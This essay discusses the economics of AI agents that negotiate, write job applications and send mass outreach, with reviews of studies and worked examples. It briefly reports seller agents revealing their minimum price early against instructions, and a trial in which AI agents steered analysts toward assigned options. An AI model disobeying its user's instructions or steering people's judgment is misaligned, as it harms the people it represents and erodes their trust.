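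Outcomes can be lopsided even when both sides use the same model. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) studied the sale of a house for which the seller would take at least $225,000 and the buyer would pay at most $235,000. People typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000. Each of four small OpenAI models negotiated against itself 100 times. The median price was $225,000 for two of them, which gave the buyer the entire gain, and prices for the other two also favoured the buyer. Seller agents on three of the models often revealed their minimum price early, against instructions.

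Shah and colleagues report prices but not how often deals failed, so their evidence is about how the gains from a deal are split. They conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but this is weakly supported because they tested only four small models from one company. A later study with a wider range of models found that better models do negotiate better.

### What an upgrade buys

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between a supplier and a retailer. The two agents had to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the retailer knew whether demand would be high or low. Ordering the right quantity increased the total gain, so the agents could create value as well as divide it. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When each model negotiated against itself, more capable models created more value.

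| Models | Deals reached | Share of possible gain achieved | Contracts that lost one side money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100% | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 91.0% | 19.2% |

Most of the missing value came from poor contract terms, and about a quarter came from failed deals. Two older models that don't reason step by step before answering signed nearly all the loss-making contracts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also in the baseline group, achieved 98.7% of the possible gain.

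Liang and Xu also paired OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.2, with its smaller GPT-5-mini. The table gives the buyer's share of the gain.

| | Seller uses GPT-5-mini | Seller uses GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer uses GPT-5-mini** | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| **Buyer uses GPT-5.2** | 52.3% | 37.9% |

Each side gets a larger share by upgrading to a more capable agent, whichever agent the other side uses. If both upgrade, the buyer ends up with slightly less than if neither had, much as the New Jersey lawyers largely cancelled each other out. Unequal pairs achieved about as much of the possible gain as equal ones, so inequality mainly affected how the two sides divided it.

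Upgrading both sides may still create some value. Flagship models achieved 2.5 percentage points more of the possible gain than mid-tier ones, or 25 pounds on a contract with a possible gain of 1,000 pounds. If the two upgrades together cost more than that, the choice could become another prisoner's dilemma.

But a more capable model doesn't always get the larger share. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, created almost as much value as the other flagships when it negotiated against itself, but it kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to them. Instructions mattered even more. Each agent's instructions stated how much both sides would lose from delay, and these figures accounted for 90% of the explained variation in shares. *Project Deal* compared two models from one company, so the link it found between capability and better prices may not hold across companies.

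### Disadvantages that users don't notice

Competition might correct these inequalities. Shahidi and colleagues expect firms to compete to supply agents, and expect demand to depend partly on quality. If Ben's agent gets him bad prices, he can switch to another, but only if he notices that the prices are bad.

In *Project Deal*, 28 people were represented by Opus in one mixed market and by Haiku in the other. They saw both sets of purchases and sales without knowing which model was responsible for each. Seventeen preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a split that could easily be due to chance. Across all participants, Opus's deals had an average rating of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties.

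Anthropic takes this as a sign that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off. People may instead have cared more about which items they got than about a couple of dollars, in which case the Haiku users lost little that mattered to them. With only 28 people, the ranking can't rule out a real preference for Opus either. But these people could compare two results side by side, while an ordinary customer sees only one.

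Even a careful customer would struggle to detect a difference of this size. Suppose a better agent saves Ben 2.50 pounds on a typical purchase, and prices for such purchases vary with a standard deviation of 10 pounds. He would need about 130 purchases with each agent before the average saving was twice the difference that chance alone typically produces.

Expertise may not do much to protect people from being steered by an AI agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent was assigned to favour. The task was statistical analysis, so the trial is only suggestive evidence about shopping.

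A consumer organisation could run thousands of test negotiations and publish the results. This would help most with plain failures, such as exceeding a budget. Ranking agents by the prices they get would be harder, because Liang and Xu found that a model's share depends on which model it faces and whether it is buying or selling. A large company can test its agent against its actual suppliers' agents before using it, but Ben probably can't.

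### Whether unequal shares matter

Suppose Ana and Ben both have mediocre agents, which agree on 100 pounds for the bicycle four times out of five. Each expects to gain 16 pounds. Ana then gets an excellent agent that always reaches a deal, at 90 pounds. Her gain rises to 30 pounds and Ben's falls to 10, so the total rises from 32 to 40. The outcome is efficient, and Ben still does better than he would without a sale. An objection on his behalf is therefore an objection to the premise that an efficient result is good.

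If a pound matters equally to Ana and Ben, her extra 14 pounds count for more than his lost 6 by an impartial standard. With the logarithmic formula from the earlier rent example, Ben's loss outweighs Ana's gain if her income is more than about 2.3 times his. This could happen often if richer people buy better agents. If the advantage went to Ana in one deal and Ben in the next, they would both come out ahead over time.

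Giving each user a separate agent doesn't always raise the total benefit, either. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues simulated four settings in which users shared a resource, such as the money for a group food order. The groups did worse with an agent for each user than with one agent for everybody.

### Who will have the better agent

The public already negotiates at a disadvantage. A person might buy a car once in ten years from someone who sells several a week. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2025) argues that widely available agents could narrow such gaps by comparing prices, flagging deceptive offers and haggling for their users. They could also fill in forms and find benefits that people are entitled to. The cost of running models is falling, and a basic version may be good enough for most tasks. Evidence for this is that mid-tier models create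 nearly as much value as flagship ones.

But Sharp and colleagues also describe how agents could widen the gaps. Companies may reserve better planning and greater reliability for customers who pay more. Large firms can run many agents at once and improve them with private data. A landlord with 2,000 flats could learn from every negotiation what tenants will accept, while Ben rents one flat. Zhu and colleagues worry that shoppers using small models on their phones may face merchants using large models in the cloud.

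Both arguments could be right, because they largely concern different things. A cheap, competent agent saves Ben from missed deals and loss-making contracts even if the landlord's is better. His share of the gain depends more on the difference between the two agents, so it may not grow if the landlord's agent improves as fast as his.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether this inequality would be worse than existing inequalities, and adds that agents could reduce online platforms' power over users. It lists two remedies that others have proposed. Free basic agents, which Krier supports, would mainly prevent the worst deals. Certificates of ability would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. That could work in a second-hand market with many sellers, but it wouldn't help Ben if the landlord with the more able agent owns the flat he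 wants.

Sellers could also post one price for everybody, which would leave a stronger agent nothing to haggle over. Some worthwhile deals would fail, as they did under the fixed price in the earlier bargaining example. Because the seller would choose the price, Ben would benefit only if competition kept it low.

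## Costly signals when effort becomes cheap

The work that Ana and Ben put into their applications can move a job from one of them to the other, but it can also inform the employer. If a weak candidate finds it harder to write a good application than a strong candidate does, the employer can learn something by comparing the two. Economists call such an application a costly signal, an action that reveals a hidden quality because it is harder or more expensive for people who lack that quality. Loyal agents make good applications easy for everyone, so they can destroy information that employers relied on, even if every application is truthful.

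### Spence's model

The economist Michael Spence set out the theory of costly signals in 1973, and most later research has applied it to education. Suppose a weaker worker produces 1 and a stronger worker produces 2, in thousands of pounds. Employers can't tell them apart, and competition makes them pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce. A signal of size *e* costs the weaker worker *e* and the stronger worker *e*/2. For a job application, *e* might be how carefully the applicant tailored it to the job.

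Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone whose signal reaches *e*, and 1 to everybody else.

- A weaker worker who sends the signal ends up with 2 − *e* instead of 1, which isn't worth the trouble if *e* is at least 1.
- A stronger worker who sends it ends up with 2 − *e*/2 instead of 1, which is worthwhile if *e* is less than 2.

Any *e* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, and employers are right to pay more for the signal even if sending it doesn't make anyone better at the job.

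### How AI changes the signal

The effect of AI depends on whose costs it cuts most.

| | Cost to a weaker worker | Cost to a stronger worker | Smallest signal that separates them | What a stronger worker spends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | *e* | *e*/2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| AI cuts both costs by 90% | *e*/10 | *e*/20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| AI helps weaker workers more | *e*/10 | *e*/12 | 10 | 0.83 |
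| AI makes the costs equal | *e*/10 | *e*/10 | None | – |

If AI cuts the cost of signaling by the same proportion for stronger and weaker workers, say to a tenth, the stronger workers send ten times as much of the signal at the same total cost as before, much like the rivals in the contest model when effort got cheaper. If AI makes the cost equal for both groups, any signal worth sending for a stronger worker is also worth sending for a weaker one. Employers then can't use the signal to tell them apart, so they pay everyone according to average productivity.

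*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) analyses the cases in between. When AI makes imitation easier, stronger applicants have to do more to stand out. The employer can still see everyone's ability, but the extra effort can outweigh what the AI saves the stronger applicants. An AI company can profit from improving its tool for weaker applicants, because stronger ones then have to buy more help. Each customer's agent could be perfectly loyal while the company gains from the competition between customers. This result comes from a model, and Vaccari doesn't show that any company does this.

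### What happened on Freelancer.com

The best evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where people apply for short online jobs by naming a price and writing a proposal. In April 2023, the site gave some paying members a tool that writes a proposal in one click. Employers can't see who has used it.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 61,000 coding jobs posted between 2021 and 2024 and the 2.7 million applications they attracted. To measure tailoring, they had a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, score proposals from 0 to 2 on nine questions. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the applicant had read its details and understood its goal. The other four covered general qualities such as grammar and relevant experience. The first five counted double, but a proposal got no credit for them if it nearly duplicated another by the same worker. Total scores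 could range from 0 to 18.

Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the bid by about $26, when the average bid was $149. Workers spent an average of only a minute and a half on a proposal, but those who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. So employers had good reason to value tailoring, as Spence's model would suggest.

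By 2024, a one-standard-deviation improvement in a proposal's score was worth about 15 dollars, and higher scores no longer predicted better work. Proposals written with the site's tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among these AI-written proposals, the ones that took longer scored lower. Scores varied more than before, but employers could learn much less from the differences.

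Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs, submitted in the months around the tool's launch. They measured tailoring by the keyword overlap between a proposal and the job description. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations. Access to it helped workers least if they already wrote well-tailored proposals, so it narrowed the gap between good and bad writers.

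After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) weakened by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. Employers who had hired on the site before the launch discounted tailoring more than those who hadn't, perhaps because they could compare the new proposals with the old ones.

The link with callbacks fell by 70% for proposals written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. If Ben still writes his own proposals, his effort may now earn him less because employers can't be sure it is his. This loss comes from hidden information, so nobody else necessarily gains from it. The size of the harm is uncertain because some of the remaining proposals may have been written with ChatGPT, whose use Cui and colleagues couldn't observe.

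### Who gains and who loses

AI may have changed the jobs as well as the proposals, so Galdin and Silbert isolated the loss of the signal by modeling the market before ChatGPT. In the model, each worker chooses a price and how much effort to put into the proposal, and stronger workers find this effort easier. Employers then hire whoever seems to offer the best value. Galdin and Silbert used workers' prices and effort to estimate their abilities and costs, then simulated the same market without written signals.

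| Outcome | Change without written signals |
|---|---|
| How often the ablest fifth of workers are hired | −19% |
| How often the least able fifth are hired | +14% |
| Average wage | −5% |
| Workers' total gain | −4% |
| Employers' total gain | Less than +1% |
| Combined gain | −1% |

Employers lose little, since they pay less for the less able workers they end up hiring. Able workers lose partly because they tend to have higher costs, which puts them at a disadvantage when employers choose mainly by price. Workers in the top fifth for both ability and costs are hired 24% less often.

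Cui and colleagues saw no clear change in wages, hiring or completed jobs after the tool's launch. This doesn't contradict the simulation, because the launch weakened the signal rather than removing it, and the data cover only the first few months. Employers also began to rely more on reputation, whose link with callbacks grew by 22%. But reputation may be a poor substitute. Galdin and Silbert estimate that, apart from the price and proposal, everything employers could see about a worker explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

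The simulation estimates ability largely from the effort people put into proposals, so it could rate a good programmer who hates writing as a bad programmer.

### Cover letters for full-time jobs

Freelance proposals are short, and the jobs last a few hours or days. *Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026, accepted by the Journal of Labor Economics) tested longer application letters for entry-level jobs. Students at two Dutch universities, 137 in total, had an hour to write to one of four large companies, and a randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT. The companies' recruiters graded the letters without knowing about the experiment.

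Letters from the ChatGPT group scored more than 0.2 standard deviations higher, and weaker applicants gained most. But the group was no more likely to get interviews. Recruiters cared mainly about motivation and clarity. ChatGPT didn't improve what students wrote about their motivation. It reduced grammatical errors by 39%, but its longer words made the letters harder to read. The students had GPT-3.5, so a current model might well do better.

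In a second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues asked 401 recruiters to judge some of the letters. The recruiters did no better than chance at telling which writers had used ChatGPT. Those who were told which writers had used it gave higher marks to the best letters written without it. Honest labels might therefore preserve part of the signal, but loyal agents would often have no reason to add them.

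### Writing that informs and writing that persuades

Help with writing doesn't always damage a market. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), in *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers’ resumes increases hires*, ran a field experiment with nearly half a million people on an online labour market. Those who received automated help with their résumés were 8% more likely to find work. Employers were no less satisfied with their hires, which suggests that they weren't misled, though some of the extra jobs may have come at the expense of people without the help.

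This experiment took place in 2021, and the software corrected people's writing instead of producing it. Abbas Nejad and colleagues point out that the résumés were only about 70 words long and mostly described work experience, and that most of the jobseekers had a first language other than English. A correction could make it easier to see what someone had done. In the Dutch experiment, the students already wrote good English, and their letters were meant to show how much they wanted the job.

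Galdin and Silbert distinguish between writing to inform and writing to persuade. If Ana's agent states clearly that she has a forklift licence and prefers night shifts, the employer can place her better, and will learn even more if every applicant's agent does the same. If the agent adds three thoughtful paragraphs about the company, it may persuade the employer that Ana is unusually keen, but only while other applicants' agents don't add them too. A single letter can both inform and persuade, so an agent that improves it may help the employer in one paragraph and mislead them in the next.

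Job advertisements can signal how serious an employer is about hiring, as well as describe the job. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton randomly offered employers an AI-written first draft. These employers spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job, but the number of hires didn't rise, and the extra posts came from employers who were less intent on hiring. Galdin and Silbert suggest that AI could help employers write better advertisements, but the AI-drafted posts in this experiment were more generic.

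Jobseekers had apparently been using the effort behind a post to judge whether the employer was serious. Wiles told MIT Sloan that AI breaks this link between effort and seriousness, and the AI-drafted posts that employers spent the least time on attracted more applicants. One possible remedy is to charge employers ten cents or a dollar to post a job, which would discourage people who don't intend to hire, however little time the writing takes.

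### Whether losing the signal is bad

In Spence's model, an impartial observer might welcome the loss of the signal. Suppose half of all workers are stronger, and employers reward the smallest signal that separates the two groups, *e* = 1. Weaker workers get 1, and stronger workers get 2 minus the 0.50 they spend on the signal, or 1.50. Without the signal, everyone gets the average, also 1.50. Stronger workers are no worse off and weaker workers gain 0.50, because nobody wastes effort on signaling.

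If only a tenth of workers are stronger, the average is 1.10. When the signal disappears, each stronger worker then loses 0.40 and each weaker one gains 0.10. The total still rises, since production hasn't changed and people have saved the cost of signalling.

This conclusion changes if employers use the information to put people in the right jobs. Suppose there is also a harder job, in which a stronger worker produces 4 and a weaker one makes mistakes that cause a net loss of 2. If there are equal numbers of each and employers can't tell them apart, workers would produce only 1 on average in the harder job, so everybody stays in the ordinary job, where the average is 1.50.

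With a signal, stronger workers can take the harder job, and average production rises to 2.50. The signal has to be larger, because a weaker worker could now gain 3 by imitating it. A signal of 3 costs each stronger worker 1.50, or 0.75 averaged over all workers. That leaves 1.75 per person, so in this case the signal is worth its cost.

Galdin and Silbert's simulation suggests that Freelancer.com was slightly closer to this case, since the combined gain fell by 1% even though workers no longer had to spend time on proposals. Abbas Nejad and colleagues estimate a loss of up to 0.8% in their setting. These losses are small enough that a modest benefit to poorer people could outweigh them by an impartial standard. But the simulation ranks workers by ability, not income, so we can't tell whether the people who gained were poorer than those who lost.

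A written signal also excludes able people who write poorly. Suppose Ben produces 2 but writing takes him as much effort as it takes a weaker worker, perhaps because he has dyslexia or is applying in his third language. At *e* = 1, sending the signal earns him 2 but takes effort worth 1, so he does no better than if he skips it and is paid 1. If AI makes writing equally easy for everyone and half of all workers are stronger, he gets 1.50. The old signal was unfair to Ben, and his agent corrects that injustice by making the signal useless.

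So losing this signal isn't clearly bad in itself. It is more serious when the wrong hire does lasting damage, or when employers replace writing with a signal that excludes more people.

### What employers could use instead

A replacement has to remain harder for weaker candidates, even with an agent's help. The main candidates favour different people.

| Replacement | Whom it favours | Who may lose |
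|---|---|---|
| Work history and ratings | Established workers | Newcomers |
| Referrals | People whose contacts will vouch for them | People without a network |
| Supervised tests and trials | Able people without a record or contacts | People who can't spare the time |
| Interviews | Fluent and confident speakers | People who do the job better than they talk about it |

Employers on Freelancer.com turned to work history first, perhaps because it was already available. But 71% of the workers in Galdin and Silbert's pre-ChatGPT sample had never been hired on the site when they applied. Cui and colleagues warn that established workers may benefit at the expense of such newcomers. City Journal raises the same concern about recent graduates, who often lack referrals and work samples too.

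Organised referrals can reach some of these people. In a column for Knowledge at Wharton, the economist Judd Kessler describes an experiment he ran with Sara Heller, in which randomly chosen young people received a letter of recommendation from their summer job supervisor. The letter raised employment by 4.5% over the next year and earnings by 4.9% over four years. Kessler adds that it doesn't matter if AI writes such a letter, as long as the supervisor stands by it.

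He also distinguishes signals of ability from signals of interest. An applicant who spends an hour having coffee with an employee, or volunteers to interview in person, shows interest because they can't spend that hour on another application. But the time is harder to spare for a single parent or someone who lives far away, who may want the job just as much.

Tests and trials measure something closer to the work itself. Galdin suggests in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that an employer could hire someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. This seems the fairest option for an able newcomer, if the employer pays for the trial. But more testing doesn't always provide more information. In Vaccari's model, a higher required minimum can lead the AI company to switch from serving strong applicants who stand out to helping weak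 ones blend in.

Interviews take up recruiters' time, but AI can conduct them too. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned applicants for real jobs to a human interviewer or an AI voice agent, and let a further group choose. The experiment covered 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test.

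In a study whose abstract is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more applicants starting work, and 17% more still in the job after 30 days. The last two increases are similar, which suggests that the extra recruits were about as likely to stay as the others. So AI can help employers get information from applicants, even though it makes written applications less informative.

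eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews and that recruiters took about twice as long to review the results. Nearly four in five applicants who were given a choice still picked the AI. Other jobseekers may be less willing to deal with AI. In an experiment with 4,562 people, *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* found that participation was about a quarter lower when people learned that AI would do the matching.

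*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns that interviews may also favour a way of speaking that has nothing to do with the job. This is a bigger problem when hiring programmers than customer service representatives. The AI in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment worked for the employer. If Ana's own agent could listen in and suggest answers, a remote interview might lose its value as a signal, as the cover letter did. The agent would find it harder to help her in an in-person interview or a supervised test.

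## Automated outreach and the limited attention of recipients

Even if an application still shows how good the applicant is, an employer has to read it to find out. Agents can now write applications in seconds, but people take as long as ever to read them. Sales emails, complaints and requests for advice create the same problem for whoever receives them.

### Attention as a commons

Suppose 2,000 people in a town are looking for work, and each of its 20 employers has time to read 100 applications. At first each person applies to one employer, the applications are evenly spread, and employers read them all. Ana then gets an agent that applies to all 20 for a few pence. Almost 20 employers now read her application instead of one. Employers read no more than before, so the other applicants lose almost 19 readings between them.

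If everybody's agent does the same, each employer receives 2,000 applications and reads 5% of them. On average, one employer still reads each person's application, and 38,000 applications go unread. Employers' attention is what economists call a commons, a shared resource that anyone can use without paying. It resembles a fishing ground, where each extra boat catches fish that other boats would have caught.

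Recipients are also worse off. Suppose a recruiter has time to read 100 applications and receives 100, 20 of them from suitable people. When applicants use agents, the recruiter receives 2,000, of which 40 are from suitable people. If the recruiter reads 100 at random, they will find 2 suitable applicants on average, and about one time in eight they will find none. If suitable applicants' ability is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best of 20 will average 95 and the best of 2 will average 67. The recruiter will probably hire somebody worse, although twice as many suitable people applied.

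Another AI could filter the applications first. Suppose the filter is equally accurate for suitable and unsuitable people, and the recruiter reads 100 applications chosen at random from those it passes.

| Filter's accuracy | Suitable applications it passes | Unsuitable applications it passes | Suitable applications in the 100 read |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 40 | 1,960 | 2 |
| 80% | 32 | 392 | 7.5 |
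| 90% | 36 | 196 | 15.5 |
| 95% | 38 | 98 | 28 |

The filter must be about 92.5% accurate for the recruiter to find 20 suitable applications again. At 95%, the recruiter does better than before agents arrived. But if another 2,000 unsuitable applications arrive, the 95% filter leaves only 16 suitable ones in the 100, and it would need to be 96% accurate to get back to 20.

### Why senders can gain from paying

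*Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication* (Van Zandt, 2004) models senders who compete for the attention of overloaded recipients. When messages are cheap to send, a tax on them can make every sender better off if senders know enough about the recipients or get the tax back as lump sums.

Suppose Ana runs a café and Ben repairs bicycles. Each can email a coffee lover and a cyclist, each of whom opens one email a day, chosen at random. Ana gains 10 pounds if the coffee lover opens her email and 2 pounds if the cyclist does. Ben's gains are the reverse. When emails are free, Ana and Ben write to both people, and each expects to gain 5 plus 1, or 6 pounds. If an email costs 1.50 pounds, a half chance of gaining 2 pounds is worth less than the email costs. Ana then writes only to the coffee lover and Ben only to the cyclist. Both emails are sure to be opened, and each sender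 gains 10 pounds minus the 1.50 charge, or 8.50.

In Van Zandt's model, recipients can read a fixed number of messages. Anderson and de Palma (2003), in *Information Congestion*, let them decide how many to read, based on how useful messages are on average. Senders keep joining in until

(φ/*n*)π = γ

where φ is the number of messages the recipient reads, *n* is the number sent, π is what the least eager sender gains from being read, and γ is the cost of sending. If a recruiter reads 100 applications out of 2,000 and each costs 10 pence to send, people will apply even if being read is worth only 2 pounds to them.

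When automated outreach produces more messages than recipients will read, senders waste money on unread messages and recipients waste time on useless ones. Recipients also miss messages they would have wanted, and the senders of those messages lose business. A small charge for sending drives away the least eager senders. If they are also the least useful to recipients, average quality rises and recipients choose to read more. In that case, the senders who drop out lose, but the total benefit increases.

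A charge high enough to make recipients read everything would be too high, though. Recipients ignore what senders gain from being read, so they read too little, and the best solution combines a charge on senders with a payment to recipients for reading. Anderson and de Palma admit that recipients could claim the payment without reading anything. They also find that when sending is expensive and recipients read everything, subsidising messages is better than taxing them. In separate work, they find that senders who repeat themselves to get noticed would all prefer less "shouting", and that a higher cost of sending can benefit every one of them.

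### Crowded matching markets

A further complication in a job market is that a good applicant may have accepted another job by the time an employer replies. Arnosti, Johari and Kanoria find in *Managing congestion in matching markets* that such a market can go wrong in two ways.

In a screening-limited market, applying takes little effort and there are enough jobs for most people, so employers waste effort checking applicants who are no longer available. Suppose it costs 20 pounds to check an applicant, and four out of five suitable applicants are no longer available. An employer must then check five suitable applicants on average to hire one, which costs 100 pounds. In the model, these costs can use up everything employers gain from hiring, and some employers leave the market.

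In an application-limited market, screening is easy, but applicants send many applications that nobody reads. These unread applications are most harmful when there are too few jobs. AI makes both applying and screening easier, so it could make a market either more or less application-limited.

### How many applications employers receive

James McWalter, who runs the start-up Paces, told The Pragmatic Engineer that the company had received 23,000 applications in 30 days for eight jobs in New York, or nearly 3,000 per job. According to Futurism's *If You're a Real Person Looking for a Job*, the technology publication The Markup received more than 400 applications within 12 hours of advertising for an engineer. Many followed nearly the same four-sentence pattern, and one applicant claimed to have built The Markup's website.

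These may be extreme cases, but recruitment companies have broader data. *The job application got faster. The job search got worse* (Walker, 2026) gives figures from the recruiting firm Ashby, and *Recruitment Booms as Early Turnover and Loyalty Slide in 2026* (Edwards, 2026) reports Employ's study of 6,640 organisations. Workday's figures come second-hand from *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026), by Past the Bots, a blog that sells help with résumés.

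| Company | What it counts | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | Applications per hire | About 100 (early 2021) | About 291 (2026) |
| Employ | Average applications per job | 207 (2024) | 258 (January 2026 report) |
| Workday | Median applicants per filled job | 58 (2025) | 69 (2026) |

Fortune (2025) reported that job applications on LinkedIn had risen by more than 45% in a year, to an average of 11,000 a minute in June 2025. That October, *Recruiters are ‘drinking through a fire hose’ of job applications, experts say* (Caldwell, 2025) reported a company representative's figure of nearly 9,500 a minute.

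None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. The number of applicants per job also rises when there are fewer jobs. City AM's *UK job applicants double amid AI-driven squeeze* reports that applicants per job have more than doubled in Britain since spring 2022, but attributes the rise to a slowing economy as well as AI. *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that each job seeker sends more applications than before the pandemic. That comes closer to measuring AI's effect, although people also send more applications when jobs are scarce.

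The increase varies by occupation. Joveo (2026), which sells recruitment advertising, found up to ninefold growth in some occupations between November 2022 and November 2025, but no meaningful growth in jobs that require a licence and a particular location. This pattern is consistent with agents causing the increase, since an agent can't get its user a licence, but a shortage of licensed workers would also explain it.

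Joveo also says that recruiters often hired from the first wave of applicants and never reached better ones who applied later. If so, an agent that applies within minutes gives its user an advantage unrelated to ability. The flood of applications may not slow hiring, since the average time to fill a job fell from 67 days to 63 in Employ's data. The share of new hires who stayed through the first months also fell, from about 94% to 85%, which could mean that employers are choosing worse matches or that workers are more willing to leave.

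Some recipients may find it harder than others to ignore excess messages. A recruiter who needs only one good applicant can skip many applications, but a volunteer who checks security reports for free software can't safely skip half of them, because one might describe a real flaw. A journal that read only a random tenth of its submissions would reject good research unread. If a council must consider every objection to a new building, agents that write objections would delay the decision even if they changed nobody's mind.

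### Charges and deposits

*An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposes a refundable deposit called an attention bond. The recipient sets the amount, and a stranger must pay it to have a message delivered. After reading the message, the recipient chooses whether to keep the money.

Suppose reading a message takes a pound's worth of Ben's time, and three strangers' agents each have something to send him.

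| Message | Worth to the sender | Worth to Ben | Perfect filter | Charge of 1 pound | Deposit of 1 pound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales offer | 5 | 0 | Blocks it | Sender pays | Sender pays and Ben keeps the pound |
| News from a lost friend | 0.50 | 20 | Delivers it | Friend doesn't send it | Friend sends it and Ben returns the pound |
| Irrelevant advert | 0.30 | 0 | Blocks it | Sender doesn't send it | Sender doesn't send it |

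The perfect filter matches Ben's preferences exactly, but it blocks a sales offer that is worth 4 pounds more to the sender than it costs Ben to read. The charge blocks his friend's message. Only the deposit lets through both of the messages that are worthwhile overall. It creates a price for attention, which the invisible-hand argument depends on.

The friend has to trust Ben to return the money, and Ben has a reason to set the deposit too high. Suppose he always keeps it, and the average message is worth 40 pence to him, so reading one costs him a net 60 pence. A price of 60 pence would be best overall, because each sender would then pay for the harm they can expect to do. But if senders' gains are spread evenly between 0 and 5 pounds, Ben does best to charge 2.80 pounds, according to Loder and colleagues' formula. People would then send 44% of the messages they would send for free, compared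 with 88% at a price of 60 pence.

In a job market, a deposit favours people with savings. Ana would need 200 pounds to have 100 applications outstanding at 2 pounds each. A dishonest employer could also advertise jobs that don't exist and keep the deposits. Walker cites data from the recruitment software company Greenhouse suggesting that employers aren't actively trying to fill 18% to 22% of advertised jobs, though they may have other reasons for posting them.

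Huang, Burtch and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Application Costs for Managing Congestion*, studied a large online labour market that began charging workers to apply for jobs. Workers sent fewer applications, chose jobs that suited them better and put more effort into each application, and matches improved. But they also became less likely to apply to employers who were in other time zones or spoke another language. A charge can therefore discourage people from trying something new, even if they can afford it.

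Unlike a deposit, Cloudflare's charge for website visits isn't refunded if the visit was useful. This makes sense for a website, where the main burden is the traffic and useful visits cause as much of it as useless ones. The charge could still exclude free-to-use agents whose providers won't pay it. Shahidi and colleagues expect social media sites to consider charging for posts as well.

### Caps and declared preferences

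A platform could instead limit how many applications each person sends. In the town with 20 employers, a cap of one application per person would eliminate the 38,000 unread applications. Arnosti and colleagues find that a cap can help employers in screening-limited markets, and applicants in application-limited markets with too few jobs, usually with little or no harm to the other side. A cap slightly reduces the number of matches. An application fee has the same effect on employers as a cap, but it leaves applicants worse off unless they get the money back or the application process makes screening easier. Their model leaves out individual wage negotiation. The freelance marketplaces Elance and oDesk once capped applications. They merged to form Upwork, which later moved to paid applications.

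A cap on applications hurts people with poor odds most. Suppose one employer in five would call Ana after reading her application, and one in 50 would call Ben. If employers read everything, a cap of ten applications gives Ana an 89% chance of at least one call and Ben an 18% chance. If Ben could send 100 applications, his chance would be 87%. He may still benefit from the cap if employers would otherwise leave most of his applications unread.

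Declared preferences are a gentler measure, because everybody can still apply anywhere but can mark only one or two applications as favourites. An agent can't create more of these marks, so they remain informative however easy it becomes to write applications. The research reviewed in *Stable Matching with Interviews* (2025) suggests that a few such signals can make matching more efficient. In the town, if each person had one mark and people spread them evenly, every employer would have about 100 favourites to read first. If people don't spread them evenly, someone who marks a very popular employer may find that no employer reads their application, and Arnosti and colleagues cite work in which badly coordinated signals reduce the number of matches.

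A platform can direct people towards less crowded options. In three field experiments, Bhole, Fradkin and Horton (2021) showed jobseekers how many people had already applied for a job. This moved applications towards less crowded jobs, but it also increased the total number of applications.

Kanoria and Saban suggest letting only the smaller side make first contact, so the 20 employers would approach the 2,000 jobseekers. This would stop the flood of applications, but someone with an unusual background could no longer introduce themselves to an employer who had overlooked them.

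### Verified identity

A cap does little to limit Ana's agent if it can open ten accounts. Shahidi and colleagues discuss systems that prove each account belongs to a different human, such as the World Foundation's, which scans people's irises. But a verified person can still let an agent send hundreds of messages in their name. Loder and colleagues think any realistic solution will include strong identity checks, but that these checks won't be enough on their own.

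The checks also exclude people who lack documents or won't let a company scan their eyes. If public bodies required the checks for complaints, they could stop an employee who has good reason to stay anonymous from reporting a fault.

### Filters and the next round

Recipients can have their own agents filter messages without any agreement with senders, so this approach will probably spread fastest. But when a filter wrongly rejects a message, it shuts the sender out, usually without explanation. Walker reports that only 21% of surveyed recruiters were very confident that their systems weren't rejecting qualified people.

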